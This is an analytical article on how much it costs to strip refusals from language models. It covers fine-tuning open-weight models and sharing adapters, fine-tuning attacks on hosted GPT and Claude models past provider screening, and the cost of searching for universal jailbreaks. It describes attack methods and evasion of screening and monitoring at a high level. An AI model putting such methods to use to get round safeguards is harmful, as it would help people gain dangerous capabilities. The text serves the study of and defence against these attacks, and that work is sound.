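Much of the apparent 80-fold drop in cost between the two studies, from $200 to $2.50, comes from differences in which expenses were counted. Volkov trained on two sets of examples left over from earlier projects, one of about 18,000 pairs and one of about 5,000, so the price covers only processor time. Anyone starting from scratch would have to find or make such a set. The price of the free run also leaves out the cost of the examples, and the service's operator paid for the processor.

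### A trend with thin sources

*Badllama 3* also estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. People quote these figures as a trend, but the study itself measured only the 2024 figure. An appendix explains where the numbers come from.

The 2022 figure is based on Alpaca, a Stanford project from 2023 that used 24 GPU-hours to train a raw model with 7 billion weights to follow instructions. Volkov multiplied this by 65/7 to estimate the time for a model with 65 billion weights, a little over 200 GPU-hours. So the first point on the curve is from the wrong year, is for a model that nobody trained in that project, and is for a different task, since a raw model has no refusal training to remove. The 2023 figure comes from a private communication, which readers can't check, about an earlier project on Llama 2 13B.

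The comparison also holds ability constant instead of size. Volkov matches models by their score on a general knowledge test, on which Llama 3 8B did about as well as the older model with 65 billion weights. That is a reasonable choice if the question is what it costs to get an unrestricted model of a given ability. It does mean that part of the fall has nothing to do with better attacks:

- from 223 hours to 5 minutes, with the smaller model of 2024: a factor of about 2,700
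- from 223 hours to 45 minutes, with a 2024 model of similar size: a factor of about 300

Even the factor of 300 combines faster software, smaller sets of examples and the change of task. According to Volkov's summary of earlier work, Lermen and colleagues had needed only tens of minutes for Mixtral, a model released in December 2023, so the times don't divide neatly into hours one year and minutes the next.

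Training software did get faster, and a run on a model with 70 billion weights did fit into 45 minutes. Volkov expected a further reduction of 2 to 10 times by 2025. Even if that happened, it would hardly matter to an attacker, because once a run costs $2.50, the examples and testing make up nearly all of the total cost.

### A trillion weights for under $500

The one-processor figures don't cover larger models such as Kimi K2.5, which needs five H200 processors just to run. The independent safety evaluation published in April 2026 reported that removing that model's refusals by fine-tuning takes under $500 and about ten hours.

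The budget is evidence of which method was used. Retraining a trillion weights at 16 bytes each would take about 114 H200 processors. At the $3.60 an hour that the earlier experimenter paid for each, that is about $410 an hour, so the $500 would run out in an hour and a quarter. If the ten hours were machine time, the same money would rent at most 13 processors, which is enough to load the model and train something small on top of it. Those limits allow for an adapter but not for ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning.

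Removing K2.5's refusals cost $500, which is 200 times Volkov's $2.50 for Llama 3 70B, for a model with about 14 times as many weights. If the prices are comparable, the difference arises because the K2.5 job ran 13 times as long on hardware that cost 15 times as much per hour. But the two prices may not cover the same items, so the ratio doesn't show how cost grows with model size. The K2.5 result does show that a model too large for nearly everyone to retrain in full can still have its refusals removed for $500.

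Kimi K3 raises the entry price again, to about $43 an hour for the 12 H200s needed to load it. Thinking Machines estimates that training an adapter needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, so a ten-hour job would start at around $430 in rent, plus the cost of the extra memory and any failed attempts. Users could afford to try removing K3's safety training at that price. Forkast expects minimal fine-tuning to be enough, but it infers this from research on earlier models.

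### One person pays and others copy

The adapter for Llama 3 takes up less than 100 MB, which is consistent with its 22.28 million weights taking up 45 MB at 2 bytes each or 89 MB at 4 bytes. Anyone who already has the model can add the file and get the altered behaviour at once, without training data, a rented processor or any knowledge of how the first person trained it. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to plug-ins for ordinary software.

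At 100 megabits per second, a 100 MB adapter downloads in eight seconds, while the full model at 16 bits takes more than three hours. The recipient can get the full model legitimately from the developer's official page and needs only the adapter from someone else. Small files are also easier to share privately, through a chat group or split across a few emails, where model-hosting sites can't remove them. But an adapter works properly only with the model it was made for, so each new release needs a new one.

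For someone who copies the file, the cost of removal looks like this:

*cost per user = cost of the first removal ÷ number of users + cost of copying*

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. At that average, the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent comes to 1.3 cents per download, and the $500 for Kimi K2.5 comes to 3.2 cents. A typical model has fewer downloads than the average, which is raised by one model with more than 2.5 million, and one person may download a file many times. With only 100 users, the $500 for K2.5 would still be just $5 per user.

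Raising the cost of removal has less effect when people can share finished adapters. If a developer made the first removal a hundred times more expensive, $250 instead of $2.50, someone working alone would have to pay the higher price, but others could avoid it by downloading the adapter as long as one person was willing to spend $250 and share the result.

In practice, much of what people share is complete models, which are larger than adapters. The maker of an adapter can permanently add BA to W to produce a complete model that runs at the same speed as the original, and other people then compress it for home computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusal training removed, by any method, that people had put on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original.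 These totals are approximate because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. Other counts of such models, including NPR's figure of 6,000, may also include many copies of the same work.

Producing models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. Only 24% of the accounts that produced a model also repackaged any, and 61% of producers published only one model. Removing an original has even less effect once others have repackaged it. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 files persist elsewhere.

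10a Labs also found that new projects using these models on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before automated editing tools multiplied the supply of new models and around the time one-command downloads of compressed models became common. This timing can't prove the cause, but it is what one would expect if the price of removing refusals had never held developers back and they simply wanted a file that was easy to install.

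Companies also benefit from the small size of adapters. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take 354 GB to store as adapters and 35 TB as full copies. A provider can keep one copy of a large model in memory and use it to serve many customers' adapters at once, which makes it affordable to sell fine-tuning on models whose weights customers never see.

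## Hosted fine-tuning: low prices under the provider's eye

Outsiders can't train their own adapter for a model whose weights are private, but some developers sell hosted fine-tuning. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Most presumably wanted something ordinary, such as a fixed output format. But customers can also use fine-tuning to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which cost less than 20 cents in 2023.

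### From upload to monitored use

The customer first prepares a file of requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten pairs and recommends starting with 50. The provider then screens the file for harmful content. On Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, software checks the file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the software finds any above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

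If the file passes, the provider trains the model. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), commercial services typically train a low-rank adapter or something similar, and they don't repeat the expensive safety training afterwards. They implicitly assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests after training on the customer's examples. The attacks described below all exploit that assumption.

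Some providers also test the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's guide lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any one category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and applies thresholds that customers can't change.

A model that passes runs on the provider's machines. *Surgery* (2026) notes that this makes the provider entirely responsible for the model's safety. The provider can apply the same filters it uses for ordinary customers. An attacker therefore has to get past a check of the training file, often a test of the model, and then monitoring for as long as the model is in use.

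### How the fee is calculated

Providers usually charge for training by the token:

*training fee = tokens in the file × passes through the file × price per token*

A pass is one complete reading of the file during training. In *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on commercial fine-tuning services, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples containing 3.3 million tokens, in one pass. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens at the time, in January 2025:

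*3,300,000 × 1 × ($25 ÷ 1,000,000) = $82.50*

The paper puts the cost at about $85. Its token count implies 3,300 tokens per example, although the paper elsewhere assumes that attackers use no more than 1,000. The count may cover three passes over a file about a third that size, in which case the fee would be the same.

The formula counts every token in the file, harmful or not, so the price depends on more than the number of harmful examples. In practice, an attacker would run out of money long before reaching OpenAI's size limit, which in January 2025 was 8 GB of training data. At roughly four characters per token, that is about two billion tokens, or $50,000 for a single pass. Google allowed only 4 MB at a time.

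### Ten examples in 2023

The 20-cent figure comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's then-new fine-tuning service, and retrained a small open-weight Llama 2 model on the same data for comparison. They sent each model 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and the table shows the share that received a 5.

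| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples damaged the hosted model's safety training nearly as much as fine-tuning on a hundred. Ten is the minimum that OpenAI's guide allows in a file, so fewer might have been enough. But for the open-weight model, 50 examples worked much better than ten.

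OpenAI was already screening training data, but its system let all of this through. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 examples through other checks to see what stricter screening could have caught. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, when given the usage policy, rated all 100 examples at the highest level of harm. OpenAI could therefore have stopped this particular attack with a model it already owned. The attack cost 20 cents both because screening was weak in 2023 and because the model's refusals were fragile.

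### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Qi and colleagues also trained the models on public sets of ordinary instructions, with no attempt to make them misbehave. After training on one set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 31.8% of the test requests, up from 5.5%. A second set raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. For the small Llama 2 model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with the first set and from 0.6% to 12.1% with the second.

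The researchers suggest two possible causes. A model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work against its training to refuse. Their experiments don't settle which is right. Either way, a company with no bad intentions could end up with a model less safe than the one it started with, and screening the training file for harmful content wouldn't prevent this because the file would contain none.

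The effect is smaller than that of deliberate attacks and doesn't always appear. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on 1,000 examples from one of the same public sets, and the rate barely changed, going from 0.8% to 1.3%. Kazdan and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers after training on ordinary data, although the provider's filters may explain that result.

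### The first attacks on GPT-4

Fine-tuning also removed most of GPT-4's protections, even though it was a more capable model with more safety training. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the model while OpenAI was still offering this only to selected users. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. The team uploaded 340 examples with 87,743 tokens, then tried 59 requests that broke OpenAI's rules. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 6.8% to 94.9%, or from 4 requests to 56.

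The four that the original model had answered were mostly borderline, and one asked for tax advice. The 59 requests also came from the same sources as the training examples. When the team wrote 16 more difficult requests, the trained model answered only ten directly and the other six after further conversation. So the 95% may overstate how completely the training removed the refusals. Scores on five tests of the model's general abilities fell by at most three percentage points.

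People quote the price of this attack as $245, but that is an estimate of what it would cost to repeat the work, and training accounts for only about a quarter of it:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Writing harmful requests | $135 |
| Producing and sorting the answers | $45 |
| Training GPT-4 | $63 |
| Total | $243 |

OpenAI had no public price for training GPT-4, so Zhan and colleagues multiplied the price for training GPT-3.5 Turbo by 30, the ratio between the two models' prices for ordinary use. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same file would have cost $2.10. (The paper prints that model's price as 8 cents per thousand tokens, which must be a misprint for 0.8 cents, since at 8 cents even one pass would cost $7.) Most of the total is labour and data, which the 20-cent figure leaves out.

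The researchers were working with OpenAI and told the company what they had found. OpenAI added filters, but the training file still passed them when the team tried again. Before the end of the year, Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI was blocking the file.

In their own study, OpenAI's screening had begun to work. It rejected sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples submitted to fine-tune GPT-4, but accepted the same sets for GPT-3.5. The team then trained GPT-4 on 100 harmless examples, and the share of 520 test requests that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from 0.8% to 71.2%.

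That figure reflects both the fine-tuning and a prompting technique that the researchers used with every test request. With that technique, GPT-3.5 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.7% of requests before any fine-tuning. Another version of GPT-4, fine-tuned on two harmless datasets in turn, reached 80.8% with the technique and only 3.5% without it. The fine-tuning made GPT-4 much easier to manipulate, but the model still mostly refused requests made without the technique.

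The study's summary also mentions removing core safeguards with 15 harmful examples. This result comes from a narrower experiment, in which GPT-4 learned to spread false claims about one politician. It shows that 15 examples can change a model's behaviour on a chosen subject, but it doesn't show how many are needed to remove refusals in general.

### What changed with screening

By 2025 openly harmful training data no longer worked on OpenAI's service. Kazdan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 300 harmful requests after several kinds of training, using 1,000 examples each time:

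| Training data | Harmful answers from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Ordinary data | 4.3% |
| First older attack | 1.3% |
| Second older attack | 6.0% |
| Openly harmful data | Blocked |
| The team's new attack | 57% |

The two older attacks left the model giving fewer harmful answers than before any training. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly than its standard ones, which would also explain the low figure for ordinary data, but they didn't have the access to confirm this. The paper is also inconsistent about these comparisons. In the text, the team writes that it tried no other attacks on commercial models because of the cost, but one of the tables reports results from such attacks. This inconsistency doesn't affect the 57% for the new attack. On Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that the team trained through Amazon's cloud service,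 the new attack raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 72%.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) found that a standard moderation tool flagged no examples in most of the attack datasets tested, so screening examples one at a time can miss an attack.

The fee for a reported attack rose from under 20 cents in 2023 to about $85 in 2025, a factor of more than 400. OpenAI's price per token was about three times as high for GPT-4o as it had been for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the new attack used about 130 times as many tokens. Screening had ruled out the small, openly harmful file, but it may not explain all of the increase in tokens. The 2025 team set itself a budget of $100 and spent most of it without looking for the smallest file that would work on GPT-4o, so a cheaper attack may exist.

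### Three companies' models for about $50 a job

FAR.AI ran a broader test the same year. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked nine hosted models: five from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1; three from Google's Gemini family; and Claude 3 Haiku. Their main experiments used 100 harmful examples. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

The team measured success with a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model answered and how specific and convincing the answer was. Their most effective method scored 0.8 or more, while none of the strong jailbreak prompts they tried on models without any special training reached 0.6. The training produced noticeably better answers than prompting did, although the score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Three of the four OpenAI models the team tested did about as well as before on a general knowledge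 test, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse.

In this study, ten harmful examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals from two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The study is often associated with that figure, but Murphy and colleagues didn't show that ten would be enough on the commercial services of 2025. They varied the number of examples on open-weight models because those runs cost little, each taking about 15 minutes on one rented processor.

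OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not, so the researchers could use Google's service to compare openly harmful data with data prepared to pass the other companies' checks. The openly harmful data did more damage, by about 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10 to 20 points for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Screening can therefore weaken an attack even when it fails to stop it, but it helped much less with the newer model, which was easier to corrupt with either kind of data.

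Murphy and colleagues report that removing the safeguards from GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total. These times don't include developing the method. By a rough count, their main comparison required 16 training jobs for each of seven models, which comes to $5,600 in fees at $50 per job, excluding salaries. Someone who uses a published method avoids most of this expense, provided the method still works.

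### How providers have responded

OpenAI pays outsiders who report security flaws through its bug bounty programme. Kazdan and colleagues reported their attack to the company on 17 January 2025 and received a bounty on 21 February. Anthropic also confirmed that it understood the problem, and both companies agreed to publication. Such reports give providers time to act before an attack becomes widely known.

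Stricter screening also has drawbacks for the provider. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged almost 10% of the examples in an ordinary public dataset that Kazdan and colleagues used, so a provider that rejected every file containing a flagged example would turn away many honest customers. Customers may also object to close inspection if their data is private or commercially sensitive.

Testing the finished model avoids some of these difficulties, because it measures the result of the training whatever the file looked like. It would catch cases where a company's harmless data had accidentally weakened the model's refusals. It is less reliable against someone who expects the test, since Qi and colleagues showed that a model can pass a standard set of harmful requests and still retain harmful behaviour. OpenAI's guide doesn't give a start date for its 13-category test, so we can't use the attacks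 published in 2025 to judge how well that test works.

Providers can also change the training itself. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of proper refusals into a file of 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. When the training data was ordinary instructions, even adding 1,000 refusals reduced the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. A provider could add such examples to every customer's file, but it would have to pay for the extra training or charge for it, and check that the refusals didn't make the model worse at the customer's task.

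Another defence has the original model write the first few words of each reply before the fine-tuned model takes over. Kazdan and colleagues tested it on open-weight models against older attacks that used only harmless data. The attacks' success rates fell from between 37% and 79% to roughly what they had been before fine-tuning. The defence did much less against the researchers' own attack, which still succeeded on 29% to 60% of requests. It is practical only for a hosted model.

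Finally, a provider can limit access to fine-tuning. OpenAI may restrict an account if it detects repeated suspicious activity, and it has closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. The newest models its guide lists for this kind of training are three versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the published attacks already cover the most recent models available for it.

### What the training fee leaves out

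When the provider may refuse the job, the training fee doesn't reflect all the time and risk an attack involves. A rejected job may not add to the bill. Microsoft, for example, doesn't charge if a job fails because of harmful training data or if the finished model fails the safety test. But the attacker then has to prepare another file and wait for another decision, and each failure gives the provider another reason to look at the account.

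If each submission has the same chance *p* of producing a usable model, an attacker needs 1/*p* submissions on average, and all but one of them fail. The expected cost is then:

*expected cost = (work per submission ÷ p) + (number of failures × chance of losing the account × cost of replacing it) + training fee*

This example assumes that the provider charges the $85 fee only for the successful job. The other figures are invented. Each submission takes $80 of work, one failure in four leads to a lost account, and replacing an account costs $100.

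| Chance that a submission works | Work | Lost accounts | Training fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $0 | $85 | $165 |
| 20% | $400 | $100 | $85 | $585 |
| 10% | $800 | $225 | $85 | $1,110 |

The total rises almost sevenfold from the first row to the last, while the training fee stays the same. No published study measures the chances of a rejected file or a ban for a real service. Researchers seldom report how many files a provider rejected before accepting one, and a team in contact with the provider has little reason to fear a ban. Someone acting alone would have to guess both chances.

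A successful attacker can't spread the cost over thousands of users, as the maker of an adapter can, because other people can't download the fine-tuned model. The attacker could share the account, but one ban would then shut everyone out. The attacker could also share the training file, at least until the provider recognises it, as OpenAI did with the file from Zhan and colleagues.

Even if nobody notices a model, the provider will eventually shut it down. OpenAI will retire all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026, according to its retirement schedule, *Deprecations*. That includes any GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose refusals someone paid 20 cents to remove in 2023.

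## Inference-only access: the price of finding a jailbreak

Someone who can only send prompts can't remove safety training. They can search for a jailbreak, paying for each query, and use any they find until the provider patches the model or bans the account.

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the most detailed attempt to measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost them about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

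### Fifteen hundred candidates

The team collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a sample of 1,500 candidates on each model. The software assembled 1,000 of these at random. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) specified the other 500, favouring components that tend to work. Each candidate is a template that can carry any harmful request, so the team could try each one on many requests.

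There were 360 test requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, which outside specialists had reviewed. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. Specialists disagreed about some of the technical requests on chemistry and explosives, but without a jailbreak the models refused almost all of them.

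Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 queries per model. FAR.AI tested in three stages instead, and dropped most candidates early:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 60,000 queries per model, a ninth of the full number. The team scored each domain separately, so a candidate could drop out in one and continue in another. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed the third stage in at least one domain.

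The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks, because FAR.AI's automatic judge misses nearly a quarter of real successes. At its measured error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail, and one would have to work on 98% to pass. The judge may miss fewer successes when a jailbreak is strong, so 98% is a rough figure, but FAR.AI probably found more working jailbreaks than it counted.

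### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,650 and $5,000.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. For that case, Timm and colleagues estimate an expected cost, which is roughly:

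*expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates*

The price per attempt depends on how many tokens each query uses and what the provider charges per token. A provider that doubled its prices would therefore double the measured cost of a jailbreak without improving its safeguards.

FAR.AI's estimate assumes that the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. The remaining candidates get a full test of 103 attempts, including the first 8. That is the number needed to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 441 attempts, while a 20-point difference would take only 21. The expected cost rises roughly in line with the size of the full test, so an attacker who can tolerate an unreliable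 jailbreak pays much less.

The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If 2% of candidates work, the attacker tries about 50 before finding one.

The last term is a correction that raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two candidates by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out components common to the whole pool. Two candidates that each have three components and share two of them have an overlap of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If these were the only two successes and both were equally reliable, the correction would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ten successes with identical components would give a correction of 10, so they would count as a single discovery.

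Here is the whole calculation with invented inputs. Each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of candidates survive the first 8 attempts, 2% of all candidates are universal and always pass the tests, and the correction for near-duplicates is 2.

- attempts per candidate: 8 + (10% × 95) = 17.5
- candidates tried: 1 ÷ 2% = 50
- expected number of queries: 17.5 × 50 × 2 = 1,750
- expected cost: 1,750 × $0.02 = $35

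If the attacker gave every candidate the full 103 attempts, the search would take 10,300 queries and cost $206.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. When an attacker draws candidates from a fixed pool in random order, the wait for the first success depends on how many candidates work, not on their similarity. The correction is easier to justify when measuring how exposed the model is, because a provider can disable all the candidates that share an idea by blocking that idea.

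### Several prices for the same model

The table gives the average cost together with the expected cost in each domain for an attacker who screens candidates first.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
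| Average cost, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Expected cost, chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Expected cost, biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Expected cost, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Expected cost, explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Expected cost, cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

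The expected costs are higher than the averages partly because they apply to one domain at a time. A jailbreak for chemical requests counts towards Grok's $58 but does not help someone planning a cyberattack. The expected costs also include the longer test and the correction for near-duplicates.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a third figure for Grok 4.5, an average of $24 for the cyber domain alone, where the table has $206. This average can be lower than the overall average of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each domain's average but only once in the overall figure. For an attacker who starts from nothing and wants one reliable cyber jailbreak, $206 is the better estimate.

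The technical report gives $58 as the average cost of developing a universal jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the candidates was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The launch post states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from that model in every domain tested. The report doesn't support this if "attack" means a universal jailbreak.

Skipping the screening raises the expected cost from $581 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain, and from $102 to $719 for Grok 4.5 on chemical requests. Shortening the screening can save money. In the median domain, going from 8 screening attempts to 3 lowers the expected cost for Grok 4.5 from $164 to $122. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak in every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, followed by Gemini.

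Expertise makes an even larger difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-chosen candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with that red-teamer's experience would usually need to test only a few candidates, so they would spend much less than $58 or $278 on queries, though their time would also cost money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the press release, combines the two pools and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok, each a different combination, though many share components.

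A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of them was universal for biology on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

### What "over $14,200" means

FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it has no price for one. The $14,200 figure comes from a standard statistical rule for searches that find nothing.

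Suppose a share *p* of all possible candidates would work. The chance that *n* random candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 candidates in 1,000 would work. An attacker searching at random would then have to test at least 333 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each one gives a minimum expected cost:

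*statistical floor = cost of testing a candidate × number tested without success ÷ 3*

The floor depends on how long the researchers searched. If FAR.AI had tested 2,000 candidates and still found nothing, the floor would have been about twice as high for the same model. The floor also doesn't show which of the models that reach it is harder to jailbreak. For biology, it is $14,200 for all four models, including the two that are cheap to jailbreak in other domains.

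The widely quoted gap of "more than a hundredfold" comes from dividing this floor by Grok's average cost of $58, which mixes two kinds of estimate. If we use Grok's expected costs instead, the floor is 139 times as high for chemical requests and 69 times as high for cyber requests. These gaps are still very large, but they apply to only one search method, and another method could cost well below $14,200.

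In the same month, another group of testers reported a different result for GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's 9 July 2026 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some of them within hours. AISI's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside information or privileges that ordinary customers don't have. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the weaknesses before FAR.AI began its tests a few days later. The two results are compatible, but they show that finding a jailbreak depends heavily on who is searching and what access they have.

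### What the leaderboard leaves out

The cost formula assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The report lists 11 technical contributors, and the $58 doesn't include any of their time. Timm and colleagues say that for people without the software, the figures show only how hard the models are to jailbreak relative to one another. Similarly, the launch post says that the figures don't represent market prices.

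FAR.AI's judge checked whether an answer was relevant, specific and usable, but not whether it was correct, and some jailbreaks make a model less capable.

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which change the next prompt in response to the model's last answer. FAR.AI fixed all its candidates in advance, including the follow-up messages in some of them. It left adaptive attacks for a later version because repeating the process for hundreds of requests and candidates would have cost too much, though it acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work better against the most robust models.

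Other tests suggest this omission matters for the models that did best. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

Cisco researchers tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. The rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly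 high rate with single prompts but the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. These rates don't measure the share of requests that a universal jailbreak unlocks, so we can't convert them into FAR.AI's prices. They show that the ranking of models can change with the kind of attack, which FAR.AI's checks on its own formula could not reveal.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88% to roughly half that. FAR.AI ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak. An attacker who can choose a lower level may pay less than the leaderboard suggests.

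### Hours and rewards

When a skilled person works by hand, labour probably costs more than queries. AISI therefore measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made it answer requests about biological misuse. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

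At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $17 for the first model and $700 for the second. The seven hours of work would cost as much as FAR.AI's $14,200 only if the expert charged about $2,000 an hour. AISI tested older models than FAR.AI did, and newer ones may take longer to jailbreak. But an expert can jailbreak a well-defended model for much less than a random search would cost.

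AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and reports that the answers they produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI talk, Davies puts the time needed to find one at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, in which biology was the only domain where random search failed on all four models. Companies have put particular effort into biology, and AISI points out that some monitoring systems are built to catch only one category of request. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and the effort a company puts into its safeguards seems to matter much more.

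Anthropic has recorded the hours people spent trying to jailbreak its classifiers and the rewards it offered them. These classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and replies for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an early version in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody found one that met its standard. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them completed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

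The prize money comes to about $15 for each hour that participants worked. Most participants received nothing, so the prize money understates what the search would have cost if Anthropic had paid everyone for their time. A reward measures what a company will pay to hear about a weakness, which may be more or less than the weakness is worth to a criminal. Anthropic's $15,000 is close to FAR.AI's $14,200 only by coincidence.

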